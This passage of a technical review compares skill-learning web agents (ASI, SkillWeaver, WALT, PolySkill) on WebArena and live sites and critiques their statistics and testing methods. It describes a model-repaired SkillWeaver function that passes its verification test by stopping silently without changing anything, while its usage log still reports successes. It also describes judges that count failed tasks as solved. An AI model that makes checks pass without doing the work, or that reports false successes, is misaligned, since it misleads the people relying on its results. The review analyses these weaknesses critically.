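The benefit also depends on the model. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan et al., 2025) compared AWM with its own memory system on most of WebArena. AWM raised the score from 40.5% to 44.1% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 46.7% to 47.6% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but lowered it from 41.7% to 40.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A weak model may also write poor workflows. *Exploring the Pre-Conditions for Memory-Learning Agents* (Shah, 2025) found minimal gains when AWM ran on open-weight Llama and DeepSeek-R1 models, but workflows written by a strong GPT model raised success by 64–87%.

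### A first attempt at functions

AWM's workflows already contain actions in code form, such as `click('42')`. Wang and colleagues had a model turn these into plain sentences and found that the format made little difference on Mind2Web when the agent only read its skills. The agent got 45.4% of steps right with sentences and 45.1% with code, and completed 3.6% of tasks with sentences and 4.8% with code.

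Agent Workflow Memory also wrapped each workflow in a function that the agent could call as a single action, like a click. Accuracy per step rose by 1.3 points, but the share of tasks completed fell from 4.8% to 3.6%, and the agent called the functions in only 18.5% of tasks.

On many flight-booking sites, for example, typing "New York" into the departure field opens a list of nearby airports, and the user has to pick one. A function that fills in all the fields in a fixed order can't respond to the list, but a model following a text workflow can read it at its next step.

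Element numbers cause similar trouble because they can change whenever a page reloads. A stale number in a text workflow does little harm, since the model looks at the current page and can choose the right element. But a function that contains `click('42')` will click whichever element is now numbered 42.

### How ASI builds and tests a function

ASI starts with the ordinary primitive actions, learns while it works through the test tasks, and tests its functions by running them. Suppose that the agent has to answer a question about customer reviews in a shop's administration panel. It clicks on the Marketing menu, clicks on the entry for reviews, reads the page and sends the user its answer. ASI then proceeds as follows:

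1. A language model judges whether the agent solved the task. It receives the request, the agent's actions, the final page and the answer, with instructions to be strict. ASI learns only from attempts that the model judges successful.
2. A model cleans the trajectory. It condenses the agent's long deliberation at each step into a line about the action and its effect, such as "Clicked the SALES link to access the Orders section".
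3. The model looks for reusable parts and writes them as Python functions. It may write none. The instructions limit each function to between two and five steps and require documentation with example calls.
4. The model rewrites the trajectory so that it uses the new functions. In the example, the two clicks become a single call to `open_marketing_reviews()`.
5. ASI cuts off any primitive actions that follow the last function call, including the agent's answer. Without the cut, the answer from the first attempt would leak into the test, and the task could count as solved even if the function did nothing.
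6. ASI runs the shortened trajectory on the website, and the agent continues from there on its own. The functions enter the library only if the run passes three checks: the agent has solved the task, it has used at least one new function, and every function call has changed the page.

In outline, the function looks like this, with capitals standing for the elements:

```python
def open_marketing_reviews():
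    click(MARKETING_MENU)
    click(REVIEWS_ENTRY)
```

On later tasks, the agent can choose `open_marketing_reviews()` just as it would choose a click. FRIDAY also ran a new tool once, but in ASI the agent has to solve the task a second time with the new function, and the cut in step 5 forces it to find the answer again.

### What the checks let through

Letting the agent finish the test by itself can allow a broken function into the library. Suppose a function's first click works and its second fails. The run already passes two of the three checks, because the agent has used the function and the page has changed. If the agent then notices the problem and completes the task with primitive actions, the run passes the third check too.

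Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues (2026), in *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?*, measured how often an agent passes the test even though its new function fails. On WebArena's shopping site with GPT-5.4-mini, the function failed immediately in 72.2% of test runs, and the agent still passed 54.2% of those, or about 39% of all test runs. With Gemini 3 Flash, the function failed in 33.3% of test runs, and the agent passed 69.0% of those, or about 23% of all test runs. A common cause of failure was an element number that had changed when the page reloaded for the test.

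ASI also tests each function only on the task that produced it, so the test doesn't catch values hard-coded from that task. For example, `fill_refund_request_form`, a function in Hajimiri and colleagues' shopping library, always gives the reason "It broke after just three days of use". FRIDAY's dark-mode tool had the same fault.

The documentation can also mislead the agent. When asked to change the delivery address of a recent order, an ASI agent called a function for filling in the contact form and passed it the element number 1381, copied from the example in the documentation. The call failed. An agent without skills went to the address book, found that the site did not allow changes to an existing order's address, and correctly told the user so.

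The language model that judges success is another weak point. ASI's judge is similar to AWM's. Hajimiri and colleagues checked the verdicts of AWM's judge against WebArena's own scoring and found that about half the times AWM wrote workflows for the shopping site, the task had failed. On the forum site, the share was between 11% and 19%. They argue that a better model would not solve the problem, because the judge does not see the pages the agent passed through. To check whether a reported price appeared on a page, the judge would need to see that page.

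The functions are also short, averaging about 2.4 primitive actions with Gemini, so each call saves little. To break even, a function that replaces two decisions, each 95% reliable, must work 95% of the time. One remedy is to let functions check the page's state. *Lifting Traces to Logic*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, criticises existing skill induction for producing "state-blind" scripts and adds explicit conditions to the code.

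### Text and code on WebArena

ASI's developers tested it on WebArena with Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

| | No skills | Text skills (AWM) | Code skills (ASI) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks solved | 32.7% | 36.3% | 40.4% |
| Average steps per task | 5.6 | 5.9 | 5.0 |

The reported improvements of 23.5% and 11.3% are relative gains. In percentage points, ASI scored 7.7 higher than the agent without skills and 4.1 higher than AWM. On 812 tasks, a 7.7-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The 4.1-point difference is less certain, because its standard error would be about 2.4 points if the runs were independent.

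The functions saved few steps on these short tasks, even though each call counts as one step. AWM's agent took slightly more steps than the agent without skills, although with GPT-4 it had taken two fewer than the BrowserGym agent.

ASI differs from AWM in two ways at once, since it tests its skills and it stores them as code. To separate the effects, the developers ran four versions on the shopping site:

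| How the agent receives its skills | Tasks solved |
| --- | --- |
| Untested text in memory | 32.6% |
| Tested code in memory | 36.4% |
| Tested text in memory | 39.0% |
| Tested code as callable functions | 40.1% |

The percentages match whole numbers of the site's 187 tasks, which implies that the four versions solved 61, 68, 73 and 75. Testing the skills and keeping them as text therefore accounts for 12 of the 14 additional tasks, and turning them into callable functions adds only two. When the model only read the skills, text did better than code. On this evidence, ASI's advantage comes mostly from being selective about which skills it adds to the library. It added skills after 15.6% of turns, against 31.4% for AWM. A system could also run a skill as code to test it, then give the agent a text version.

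More recent experiments point towards combining code with natural language. In *SKILL.nb* (2026), an agent with code-only skills solved 31.0% of a set of hard WebArena tasks, and 38.4% when it could fall back on natural language. The best format may also depend on the model. In *WebXSkill* (2026), the larger of two Qwen models did better when it ran skills as tools, while the smaller did better when it read them as guidance.

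### The same test with models from 2026

Hajimiri and colleagues repeated the comparison with three newer models on four of WebArena's sites, leaving out the map. They ran every setup three times and counted all the tokens each system used, including those for judging tasks, writing skills and testing them.

Since AWM and ASI use tokens on this extra work, Hajimiri and colleagues gave the agent without skills a limit of 15 steps and the others a limit of 10. They also removed duplicate text from the accessibility trees of the agent without skills. The table lists the average share of tasks solved.

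| Model | No skills, 15 steps | AWM, 10 steps | ASI, 10 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44.78% | 39.34% | 41.02% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32.67% | 27.02% | 29.00% |
| Qwen 3.6-27B | 42.14% | 38.01% | 40.15% |

The agent without skills performed best with every model. With Gemini 3 Flash, it used an average of 73,600 tokens per task, compared with 99,300 for AWM and 107,300 for ASI. AWM used slightly fewer tokens than the agent without skills only with GPT-5.4-mini.

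The longer limit doesn't explain the whole result. Hajimiri and colleagues also ran the Gemini agent without skills, using ten steps and unchanged accessibility trees. Its scores, weighted by the number of tasks on each site, average about 41.4%, practically the same as ASI's 41.02% and higher than AWM's. ASI scored four points higher on the administration site and four points lower on GitLab. With this model, the skill library no longer improved reliability overall, even on websites where the agent had been learning.

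ASI's code skills still beat AWM's text workflows, but by about two points with each of the three models, down from four points in the original experiment.

The repeated runs also show that a small difference in a single run means little. With Qwen, ASI solved between 40.1% and 47.1% of the shopping tasks in three runs of the same setup. That range is much wider than the one-point gap between tested text and callable functions in the earlier shopping experiment.

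These results are limited evidence about skill libraries. The tasks are short and mostly self-contained, and Hajimiri and colleagues did not test libraries that an agent builds before it receives the tasks. They expect memory and skills to be more useful when tasks are more alike or an agent is used for longer.

### Long, repetitive tasks

ASI's developers tested one such situation by writing longer requests for the WebArena sites, each containing several related jobs, such as adding five different products to a shopping cart or matching five phone numbers to customers. They scored each attempt by the share of checkpoints reached, so an agent that put three of the five products in the cart got 60%. The table gives this score, with the average number of steps in brackets.

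| Website | No skills | AWM | ASI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shopping | 41.7% (23.5) | 68.3% (21.5) | 100% (16.3) |
| Shop administration | 58.0% (20.8) | 74.0% (18.2) | 91.0% (14.2) |
| Forum | 33.3% (23.0) | 40.0% (16.8) | 55.0% (12.8) |
| GitLab | 33.3% (40.0) | 50.0% (33.8) | 55.0% (25.4) |
| Map | 40.0% (15.2) | 65.0% (12.6) | 100% (6.2) |

Averaged over the sites, ASI scored 38.9 percentage points higher than the agent without skills and 20.7 points higher than AWM, far larger differences than on the standard tasks. One request was to change both the billing and shipping addresses. The agent without skills visited irrelevant pages until it reached the 50-step limit. AWM's agent finished in 27 steps, and ASI's finished in four, with one call to open the address settings and others to fill in the details.

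Functions suit this work well because the same short routine recurs within a single request, and a model planning five calls has less to keep track of than one planning 25 clicks. But the developers chose the tasks to bring out this strength, on sites where ASI had already learned its functions. The step limit probably also inflates the differences in success. The agent without skills averaged 40 steps on GitLab, so some of its attempts must have come close to the limit of 50.

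### From the sandbox to Target, Reddit and Google Maps

The developers then tested the skills on websites where ASI had not learned them. They paired three of WebArena's sites with real ones of the same type: the shop with Target, the forum with Reddit, and the map with Google Maps. To avoid purchases and other irreversible actions, they used only information-seeking queries, ten per site, and left out administration and software-development sites. The table again gives the score and the average number of steps.

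| Website | No skills | AWM | ASI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Target | 80.0% (5.4) | 80.0% (5.0) | 90.0% (3.4) |
| Reddit | 40.0% (4.8) | 56.7% (4.8) | 76.7% (4.4) |
| Google Maps | 63.3% (7.4) | 100% (6.2) | 93.3% (4.4) |

Unlike FRIDAY's experiments, this one tests skills in unfamiliar software. ASI's agent succeeded more often than the agent without skills on all three sites and took fewer steps. By the developers' statistical test, the chance of luck producing so large a difference in success is well under 1%. The sample was only 30 queries, though, and ASI led on Target by just one query.

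The test does not establish that skills stored as code succeed more often than skills stored as text. The developers describe ASI as significantly better than both alternatives, but they calculate a p-value of 0.17 for its lead over AWM in success rate, so chance alone would produce such a difference about one time in six. Text did better on Google Maps. Only the saving in steps was significant, and modestly so, with a p-value of 0.04.

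The product search skill that ASI learned on the WebArena shop worked on Target without changes, since the routine is the same in almost every shop. The sorting skill, `sort_by_listings()`, did not transfer because it picks an option from a drop-down menu, while Target opens a sidebar for sorting.

The mismatch did little harm because the agents usually noticed that such functions did not fit and rarely called them. An ignored skill only takes up space in the prompt, but it does not help either. Later research found that agents seldom reuse ASI's skills on new sites.

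The developers also let the agents revise their skills and add new ones on the real sites. ASI's scores stayed the same on all three sites, and its average step count fell by 0.2 to 0.4. AWM's score on Reddit rose from 56.7% to 63.3%, but its agent took more steps on every site. With ten queries per site, the agents had little chance to learn anything new.

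## SkillWeaver: practising on a website before any task arrives

SkillWeaver's agent explores a website before any user gives it a task, writes functions for whatever it manages to do there, and sees the test tasks only once this library of functions is complete. ASI builds its library from the benchmark's own tasks, so it has nothing to reuse when it first arrives at a website. FRIDAY also practised before its spreadsheet test, but a person chose the program and the Python package for it. SkillWeaver's agent gets only a website and has to work out what is worth learning.

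Three of ASI's developers helped to build SkillWeaver (Zheng, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025). The paper calls the system's functions APIs, but each is a Python function that clicks and types in a browser, much like ASI's.

### Choosing what to practise

Each round of practice begins with a proposal. The model receives a screenshot of the page, its address, its accessibility tree and a list of the skills it has already proposed, and it suggests new ones. The proposals should be short enough for a single function call, and they come in three kinds:

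- Procedural skills carry out a sequence of actions, such as entering a pill's imprint and colour and submitting the form.
- Navigational skills lead to a part of the site, such as the customer reviews in a shop's administration panel.
- Information-seeking skills collect data that would take many clicks to gather, such as every saved change in a code repository.

The model rates each idea for usefulness from 1 to 5, estimates how many clicks and text entries it would take, adds the two numbers and picks the idea with the highest total. This sum favours long procedures. An idea rated 1 that takes ten actions beats an idea rated 5 that takes five, by 11 to 10.

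The instructions also rule out single-click skills and keep the agent away from logins and user accounts. On live websites, they steer it away from creating accounts or contacting people.

### From a successful attempt to a function

For a procedural or navigational skill, the agent attempts the task on the website, repeatedly if necessary. A language model then judges whether the agent succeeded, using the task description, action log, screenshots and any error messages. If the verdict is positive, a model turns the trajectory into a Python function. For an information-seeking skill, the model writes code that reads the data straight from the page, and a separate check compares the output with the request.

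Two rules make these functions more reliable than ASI's. Each function must start by opening a particular page, so the agent can call it from anywhere on the site. It must also find elements by their role and name, such as the button labelled "Place Order", rather than by number. A program scans the code for common mistakes, and the model rewrites the function if the scan finds any.

Zheng and colleagues print a function that the agent wrote for Drugs.com, a website about medicines. It identifies a pill from the characters stamped on it. In outline:

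```python
def identify_pill(imprint, color=None, shape=None):
    """Identify a pill on Drugs.com.
    Usage log:
    - Worked for imprint "93 5510", white, oval.
    - Failed: several elements matched "Search".
    - Fixed: now looks for one particular button."""
    goto(PILL_IDENTIFIER_PAGE)
    click("Agree and Continue")
    fill("Imprint", imprint)
    choose("Color", color)
    choose("Shape", shape)
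    click(SEARCH_BUTTON)
```

The function opens the pill identifier, accepts the terms, fills in the form and submits it. The agent still has to read the results. The function takes the imprint, colour and shape as parameters, so it avoids the mistake in FRIDAY's dark-mode tool.

The usage log is in the function's documentation, where the agent can read it before deciding whether to call the function. It records which values worked, what went wrong and how the model fixed it. In this case, more than one element on the page matched "Search", and the browser library does not click when the code matches multiple elements. The model fixed this by looking for a button with a particular style name, which a redesign of Drugs.com could easily change.

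### Testing and debugging

SkillWeaver next tests the function. If it needs no arguments, the system runs it as is. Otherwise, a language model makes up suitable values. Unlike the tests in FRIDAY and ASI, this one uses fresh values, so it may expose values that the model hard-coded.

One published repair was to a function that deletes old branches of a project on GitLab. The site asks the user to confirm by typing "delete" into a text box. The function looked for a text box but found two, because the page also had a search box, so the call stopped with an error. The agent then completed the job with ordinary actions, specifying the text box inside the confirmation dialog, and the model copied this more precise description into the function.

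The test has a serious weakness, which Zheng and colleagues acknowledge. A function counts as verified if it runs without raising an error, even if it doesn't do what it should. Their example is `update_product_quantity`, which should change the stock of a product in the shop's administration panel. When the function couldn't find the right buttons, the model added a check for the button before each click. If a button is missing, the function now prints a message and stops without an error, so it passes the test without changing anything. Its usage log still lists two successful updates, which would encourage an agent to call it.

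Some skills are also hard to test because they need real data. For example, the agent tried to learn to add a collaborator to a GitLab project but had no list of email addresses that would work as test values.

### Scores on WebArena and four live websites

The agent practised on each website for 160 iterations with GPT-4o, where an iteration is either one attempt at a proposed skill or one test of an existing function. Lou, Peng and colleagues (2026) later examined the published library in *The Tool Illusion* and counted about 88 functions per WebArena site. Because that is too many to show the agent at once, a model first picks the functions that look relevant when a task arrives, and the system leaves out those whose preconditions do not hold.

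Zheng and colleagues then ran the WebArena tasks that involve a single website, with a limit of ten steps:

| | GitLab | Map | Shopping | Shop administration | Forum | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, no skills | 17.8% | 27.5% | 19.8% | 18.7% | 37.7% | 22.6% |
| GPT-4o with skills | 22.2% | 33.9% | 27.2% | 25.8% | 50.0% | 29.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini, no skills | 6.1% | 10.3% | 11.8% | 3.3% | 18.9% | 9.2% |
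| GPT-4o-mini with GPT-4o's skills | 8.9% | 16.7% | 17.1% | 7.7% | 26.4% | 14.1% |

With GPT-4o, the library raised the success rate by 7.2 percentage points, or about 55 of the 764 tasks. This gain is unlikely to be chance, and it appears on all five sites. It is about as large as ASI's gain with a different model, although SkillWeaver had not seen any of the test tasks. SkillWeaver scored lower overall than SteP, the agent with human-written workflows, but did better on the map and administration sites.

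The absolute scores are more reliable than the relative gains, which Zheng and colleagues report inconsistently. They give GPT-4o's relative gain on WebArena as 31.8% in one place and 39.8% in another, but 39.8% is the gain on live websites. For GPT-4o-mini, they give both 54.3% and 45%.

SkillWeaver's live test used tasks from Online-Mind2Web on the four websites that had at least eight tasks and that the browser software could open. The agent practised on each site beforehand, and people judged the results.

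| Website | Tasks | No skills | With skills |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drugs.com | 23 | 65.0% | 87.0% |
| Flights | 17 | 11.7% | 29.4% |
| Cookpad (recipes) | 8 | 62.5% | 75.0% |
| Cars.com | 9 | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| All | 57 | 40.2% | 56.2% |

The percentages correspond to 23 solved tasks without skills and 32 with them. Five of the nine additional tasks were on Drugs.com, where at least three of the site's 23 tasks ask the agent to identify a pill, which is what the function above does. With so few tasks, the 16-point difference would have a standard error of about 9 points if the runs were independent. The library probably helped, but the size of the effect is quite uncertain.

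On Cars.com, the agent solved one of nine tasks both with and without skills. Zheng and colleagues found that in four of the nine, the functions brought the agent to the page it needed but didn't help it understand what was on the page, which the last step required, and the agent failed there.

### Two ways to misuse a good function

Even a working function is useless if the agent doesn't call it correctly. Zheng and colleagues describe two kinds of mistake, both with examples from Cookpad.

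The agent sometimes fails to choose the right function. When asked to save a hamburger recipe, it should have called `search_recipes_by_cuisine_type("hamburger")` but didn't. The function's name was probably part of the reason, since a hamburger is not a cuisine like Italian, Mexican or Korean, the examples in its documentation. The code just types its argument into the site's general search box, so a name like `search_recipes` would have been accurate and easier to match to the task.

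At other times the agent picks the right function but gives it the wrong argument. Asked for gluten-free chocolate chip cookies without nuts, it searched Cookpad for "chocolate chip, -nuts". A minus sign excludes a word in some search engines, but not on Cookpad. Zheng and colleagues report that the search returned nothing, while the project page, OSU NLP Group's *SkillWeaver* (2025), states that it returned recipes with nuts. The page also suggests describing such quirks of a site in the function's documentation. SkillWeaver's tests would catch neither mistake, since the code ran as written.

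### What transferred

GPT-4o-mini did no exploring. It was given the library that the stronger model had built, and its score rose from 9.2% to 14.1%. This is the study's clearest evidence that skills transfer between models. A library of code is easy to pass from one model to another, and the weaker model could use procedures that it might not have worked out itself.

With the library, GPT-4o gained 7.2 percentage points and GPT-4o-mini gained 4.9. Zheng and colleagues conclude that weaker agents benefit more, which is true only in relative terms. Even with the library, GPT-4o-mini solved far fewer tasks than GPT-4o did without it.

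The skills did not transfer between websites. Zheng and colleagues use "generalization across website" to mean that the same method worked on nine sites after separate practice on each. The functions themselves would mostly fail elsewhere, because they open fixed addresses and look for labels that belong to one site. The pill function can work only on Drugs.com. As with FRIDAY and Excel, the agent had already practised on the software when the tasks arrived. The developers of PolySkill, a later system, examined how often agents can reuse SkillWeaver's functions on new sites.

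### Comparison with human-written APIs

WebArena's sites also have official APIs, which bypass the page, so Zheng and colleagues gave the same agent a set of these instead of the learned functions.

The results depended on how much of each site the official APIs cover. On the forum, which has little API support, and the shop, which has a moderate amount, the learned functions did about as well as the official ones. On GitLab and the map, which have extensive APIs, the learned functions did worse. *Beyond Browsing* (2024) similarly found that agents that use official APIs outperform agents that only browse, especially where API support is good.

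However, even GitLab's official APIs do not cover everything a user can do on the site, and someone has to add the documentation for each website by hand. Learned functions are therefore most attractive for sites without a good API, which probably make up most of the web.

### WALT: using the site's own functions

*WALT* (Web Agents that Learn Tools), by Prabhu, Dai and colleagues at Salesforce (2025), has the agent look for features that a website's designers have already built, such as search boxes, filters, sorting menus and comment forms. It turns each one into a function, which the researchers call a tool. They argue that earlier systems either copy what an agent happened to do or have it guess what might be useful, and then store the result as a fragile chain of clicks.

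WALT's main example is a request for the cheapest blue kayak on a classified ads site. An ordinary agent takes more than eight steps, including typing in the search box, opening the category menu, picking a category and opening the sorting menu. With WALT, the agent calls `search(query="blue kayak", category="Boats", sort_by="price")` and then looks through the results.

WALT builds its tools before the test, one website at a time. An agent first explores the main sections of the site and proposes a list of tools. Each then goes through a loop:

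1. A browser agent demonstrates the function, trying the available filters and sorting options. WALT records the elements it uses and alternative ways of finding them.
2. A second agent converts the recording into a script. Most of its steps are fixed, such as opening an address, clicking or reading data from the page. A step may also hand control to a language model, for things like file uploads that are hard to script.
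3. The second agent then tries to replace clicks with changes to the page's address. Many sites put search terms and filters there. On the classifieds site, for example, setting `sOrder` to `i_price` in the address sorts the results by price, so the tool never has to touch the sorting menu.
4. The agent also writes a list of the inputs the tool accepts. If a menu offers only two sorting options, the tool accepts only those two.
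5. A fresh browser agent runs the tool on test inputs. If it fails, the error goes back into the next attempt. WALT discards the tool if it doesn't pass within a fixed number of attempts.

Most tools passed at the first attempt, and a few needed four, including the one that comments on a GitLab issue. Prabhu and colleagues describe the aim as minimising a sum:

FailRate + StepCount + AgenticRatio

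The first term is the share of test inputs on which the tool fails, the second is the number of steps in its script, and the third is the share of steps that need a language model. But in the published algorithm, the loop stops at the first version that passes, so the sum describes the designers' goals more than the program's calculations.

Step 3 is the main technical difference from SkillWeaver. Changing the address skips the interface, so moving a button cannot break the script. The script can still fail if the site renames its parameters, and some functions, such as forms for creating content, still need clicks and typing. If a script fails during a task, WALT starts a new agent to finish the job. Ran Xu, who co-wrote the paper, suggests in TechTalks' *Salesforce tackles the ‘brittleness’ of web agents with new WALT framework* that users run test cases at regular intervals and repair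 tools only on the sites where they fail.

### WALT's results

WALT solved 50.1% of the WebArena tasks and 52.9% of those in VisualWebArena, a related benchmark of 910 tasks that involve images. Prabhu and colleagues compare the WebArena score with 29.8% for SkillWeaver and 40.4% for ASI. But WALT's agent used GPT-5 for planning and GPT-5-mini for operating the browser, with up to 30 steps, while SkillWeaver used GPT-4o with ten steps, so the comparison cannot show which system's skills are better.

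A fairer test keeps the agent the same and removes the tools. Prabhu and colleagues did this on the 234 classifieds tasks in VisualWebArena:

| Model operating the browser | No tools | WALT's tools | Average steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.9% | 36.4% | 7.6 → 6.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.6% | 55.3% | 10.5 → 8.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 57.5% | 61.5% | 8.9 → 6.5 |

The tools saved 1 to 2.5 steps per task and raised the success rate by 1.5 to 4 percentage points. Each of the three gains in success is small enough to be chance, though all are in the same direction. The full system scored 64.1% on these tasks because it also had a better way of reading pages with images and a second model that checked whether the task was complete. When the researchers, rather than an agent, demonstrated the tools, GPT-5-mini scored 66.0% without those extras, so there was still some room for better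 tools.

The tools hardly ever failed. The agent called the search tool 262 times on the classifieds site with almost perfect success, so most failures must have come from other parts of the tasks. In one failed task, the agent had to find the most expensive boat whose picture showed it on water, give it five stars and leave a comment. It found expensive boats and recognised the right kind of picture, but it had no tool for ratings and couldn't do that step reliably.

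In the final version of *WALT*, Prabhu, Dai and colleagues (2026) added a test on Online-Mind2Web, where they count 139 live websites. WALT found 252 tools there, fewer than two per site, and its success rate was 20.5% higher in relative terms than without tools. This is much broader evidence than SkillWeaver's test on four sites. But WALT used the tools on the same websites where it had learned them, and every new site needs another round of exploration and testing.

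### Both libraries with newer models

Lou and colleagues, at Microsoft Research and Pennsylvania State University, ran the published SkillWeaver and WALT libraries with five newer models. They also tested an agent with human-written APIs, about 437 per site. The table gives the share of WebArena tasks the agents solved without and with the functions.

| Model | SkillWeaver | WALT | Human-written APIs |
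| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 39.2 → 37.4% | 52.9 → 50.9% | 36.5 → 49.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 32.8 → 30.4% | 44.5 → 46.6% | 26.2 → 42.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 26.0 → 27.3% | 46.2 → 46.0% | 19.3 → 38.9% |
| Mistral Large 3.1 | 23.6 → 22.9% | 35.3 → 40.2% | 16.6 → 31.2% |
| GPT-5-nano | 11.0 → 13.1% | 24.4 → 28.6% | 10.1 → 22.5% |

Lou and colleagues conclude that learned functions help reliably only when the model using them is clearly weaker than the model that made them. GPT-4o, which produced SkillWeaver's trajectories, scores 22.6% without skills, and only GPT-5-nano scores clearly below that. Lou and colleagues believe that GPT-5-mini built WALT's tools, and all three models that score below it without tools gained from using them. This fits the break-even calculation, in which a better model needs a more reliable skill.

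GPT-4o's seven-point gain from functions built on its own attempts fits less well. Lou and colleagues got similar scores when they repeated the experiment, but they also found that a second model, o3-mini, had helped to write the functions, which may account for some of the gain.

To check their explanation, they rebuilt the libraries for one website each, using models of different strength. On the administration site, GPT-5 solved 43.4% of tasks without skills and 44.5% with SkillWeaver functions it had built itself, a difference of two tasks. On the forum, WALT tools made by GPT-4o lowered GPT-5's score from 47.4% to 37.7%. So even in familiar software, a strong model gained almost nothing from its own practice, and a weaker model's library could lower its score.

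Many of SkillWeaver's functions package a long, specific job, such as finding a product and marking it as on sale, and a large share were never useful to the agent anywhere in the benchmark. The scoring rule that rewards long procedures may have contributed to this. WALT had only about eight tools per site, most of them short, and its agent took fewer steps with them, while SkillWeaver's agent took about as many steps with its functions as without them. Token use generally went up with all three kinds of function.

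Human-written APIs raised every model's success rate by 12 to 20 percentage points, but the agent they were added to was weaker than WALT's. GPT-5 solved 49.9% of the tasks with the APIs, compared with 52.9% in WALT's agent with no tools.

The agent that uses a skill library has a large effect on the results, so *WebXSkill* tested SkillWeaver's and WALT's libraries in the same agent program. On 154 WebArena tasks, GPT-5 solved 59.7% without skills, 59.7% with SkillWeaver's functions and 62.3% with WALT's tools, a difference of four tasks.

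## PolySkill and SkillMigrator: using skills on unfamiliar websites

The functions that ASI and SkillWeaver produce mostly suit the website where the agent learned them. *PolySkill* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that agents still used under 9% of ASI's functions and under 3% of SkillWeaver's on websites they had not seen before.

Two later systems try to make skills work on more than one site. PolySkill uses the same skill names for all websites of one type, with separate code for each site. *Beyond Domains* (He, Cui and colleagues, 2026) presents SkillMigrator, which looks for pages with a similar layout, regardless of the type of website. Both groups tested their systems on websites that had not contributed any skills to the library, and compared them with an agent that had no library.

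### The same skill names for every shop

PolySkill is named after polymorphism, a software engineering technique in which several kinds of object share one command, but each kind has its own code for it. A drawing program, for example, can call `area()` on any shape, although circles and squares need different formulas.

For online shops, the model writes an abstract class, which is a list of skill names and parameters without working code. Each shop then gets its own class, which contains the code for that shop. In simplified form:

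```python
class AbstractShoppingSite:
    def search_product(self, name): ...
    def add_to_cart(self, name): ...
    def checkout(self): ...

    def buy(self, name):
        self.search_product(name)
        self.add_to_cart(name)
        self.checkout()

class AmazonWebsite(AbstractShoppingSite):
    def search_product(self, name):
        fill(AMAZON_SEARCH_BOX, name)
        press("Enter")
```

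The three dots stand for code that each shop has to supply. `buy` only calls other skills, so it works in any shop that has the three parts, and the model has to write it only once.

PolySkill learns in much the same way as ASI, from attempts that a language model judges successful, but it writes the skills in a different order:

1. On the first shop the agent visits, the model creates the abstract class.
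2. For each new skill, the model first adds the name and parameters to the abstract class and then writes the code in the class for that particular shop.
3. When the agent reaches another shop, such as Walmart, it retrieves the abstract class and uses the names as a list of things to learn. Once it has found a product there with ordinary actions, the model writes Walmart's version of `search_product`.

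The abstract class cannot find Walmart's search box. On its first visit, the agent has to search with primitive actions, as it would without a library, and `buy` cannot run until the skills it calls exist. Until the agent has practised on the new site, the class is closer to a text instruction than to a function, since it lists skills worth learning but cannot execute them.

PolySkill also depends on sorting websites into types. Yu and colleagues note that the boundaries between types can be fuzzy, and suggest that future agents could form the types on their own by grouping skills that do similar things.

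### What a reuse rate of 31% measures

Yu and colleagues define skill reusability as the share of skills in the library that the agent used at least once during the test, so one call in hundreds of tasks is enough. They define a separate measure for the share of tasks in which the agent used any skill.

The PolySkill paper reports a reuse rate of 31% on unseen websites for PolySkill and under 18% for earlier methods. However, its conclusion gives the share of skills that transferred as 73% for PolySkill and under 31% for earlier methods. The paper's tables do not support the 73% figure. The highest usage rate in its transfer experiments is 59.2%, for an agent tested on the site where it had practised. The 31% is more credible, since He and colleagues also list 31.0% for PolySkill on kinds of website that its training tasks did not cover.

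The comparison with earlier methods may not be like for like. He and colleagues list ASI's reuse rate as 17.4% with a static library and 23.6% with online updating. PolySkill reached 22.7% with a static library and 31.0% with updating. If the original claim rests on these numbers, Yu and colleagues compared PolySkill with updating to ASI without it. With the same setup for both, PolySkill's advantage would be 5 to 7 percentage points instead of 13.

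On WebArena's shopping tasks, the average number of steps in successful attempts fell from about 6.1 to between 3.3 and 4.4 as the skill reuse rate rose from zero to over 20%. Yu and colleagues conclude that reuse makes agents more efficient. But ASI saved the most steps despite a lower reuse rate, and reuse and step counts both changed as the agents worked through more tasks, so something other than reuse may explain part of the saving.

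PolySkill also uses tokens to build its skills. On Mind2Web, the agent without skills used about 55,400 tokens per task. PolySkill's agent needed only 49,700 to choose its actions, but writing and checking skills took another 13,400, so its total was 14% higher. Later savings would offset the extra tokens if, for every task it had learned from, the agent used its skills on about 1.4 more tasks without learning anything new.

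### Practising in one shop and shopping in another

Yu and colleagues also let the agent practise without set tasks, as SkillWeaver does. GPT-4.1 practised for 50 iterations on one of three shops, and the researchers then tested it on all three, using 50 tasks each for Amazon and Target. The table shows the success rate, with the share of skills the agent used in brackets.

| Where the agent practised | WebArena's shop | Amazon | Target |
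| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nowhere | 37.4% | 47.3% | 60.5% |
| WebArena's shop | 42.3% (14.9%) | 50.2% (3.3%) | 61.2% (2.8%) |
| Amazon | 38.1% (2.7%) | 69.5% (48.3%) | 61.5% (3.0%) |
| Target | 38.0% (2.1%) | 48.5% (3.5%) | 77.0% (52.1%) |

Practice on the same site added 22.2 percentage points on Amazon and 16.5 on Target. On other shops, the agent used under 4% of its skills and scored 0.6 to 2.9 points higher than the agent with no practice. One task on Amazon or Target is worth two points, so on the real shops, most of the gains from practice on other shops are smaller than a single task.

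Practising on two shops helped only a little on a third. After 75 iterations on Amazon and 75 on WebArena's shop, the agent scored 62.5% on Target, two points above the agent without practice, and used 3.1% of its skills there. PolySkill is designed for this situation, but while its abstract class should by then have had code for two shops, it had none for Target.

Skills transferred better between GitLab and GitHub, two websites for software developers. An agent that practised on GitLab used 12.8% of its skills on GitHub. It scored 71.5% there, compared with 66.7% without practice, a gain of three or four tasks out of 75. In the other direction, practice on GitHub raised the GitLab score only from 38.9% to 40.2%.

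The PolySkill abstract reports a gain of up to 13.9% on unseen websites. In these experiments, gains that large appear only on sites where the agent had practised, so "unseen" probably means that the site was new when learning began.

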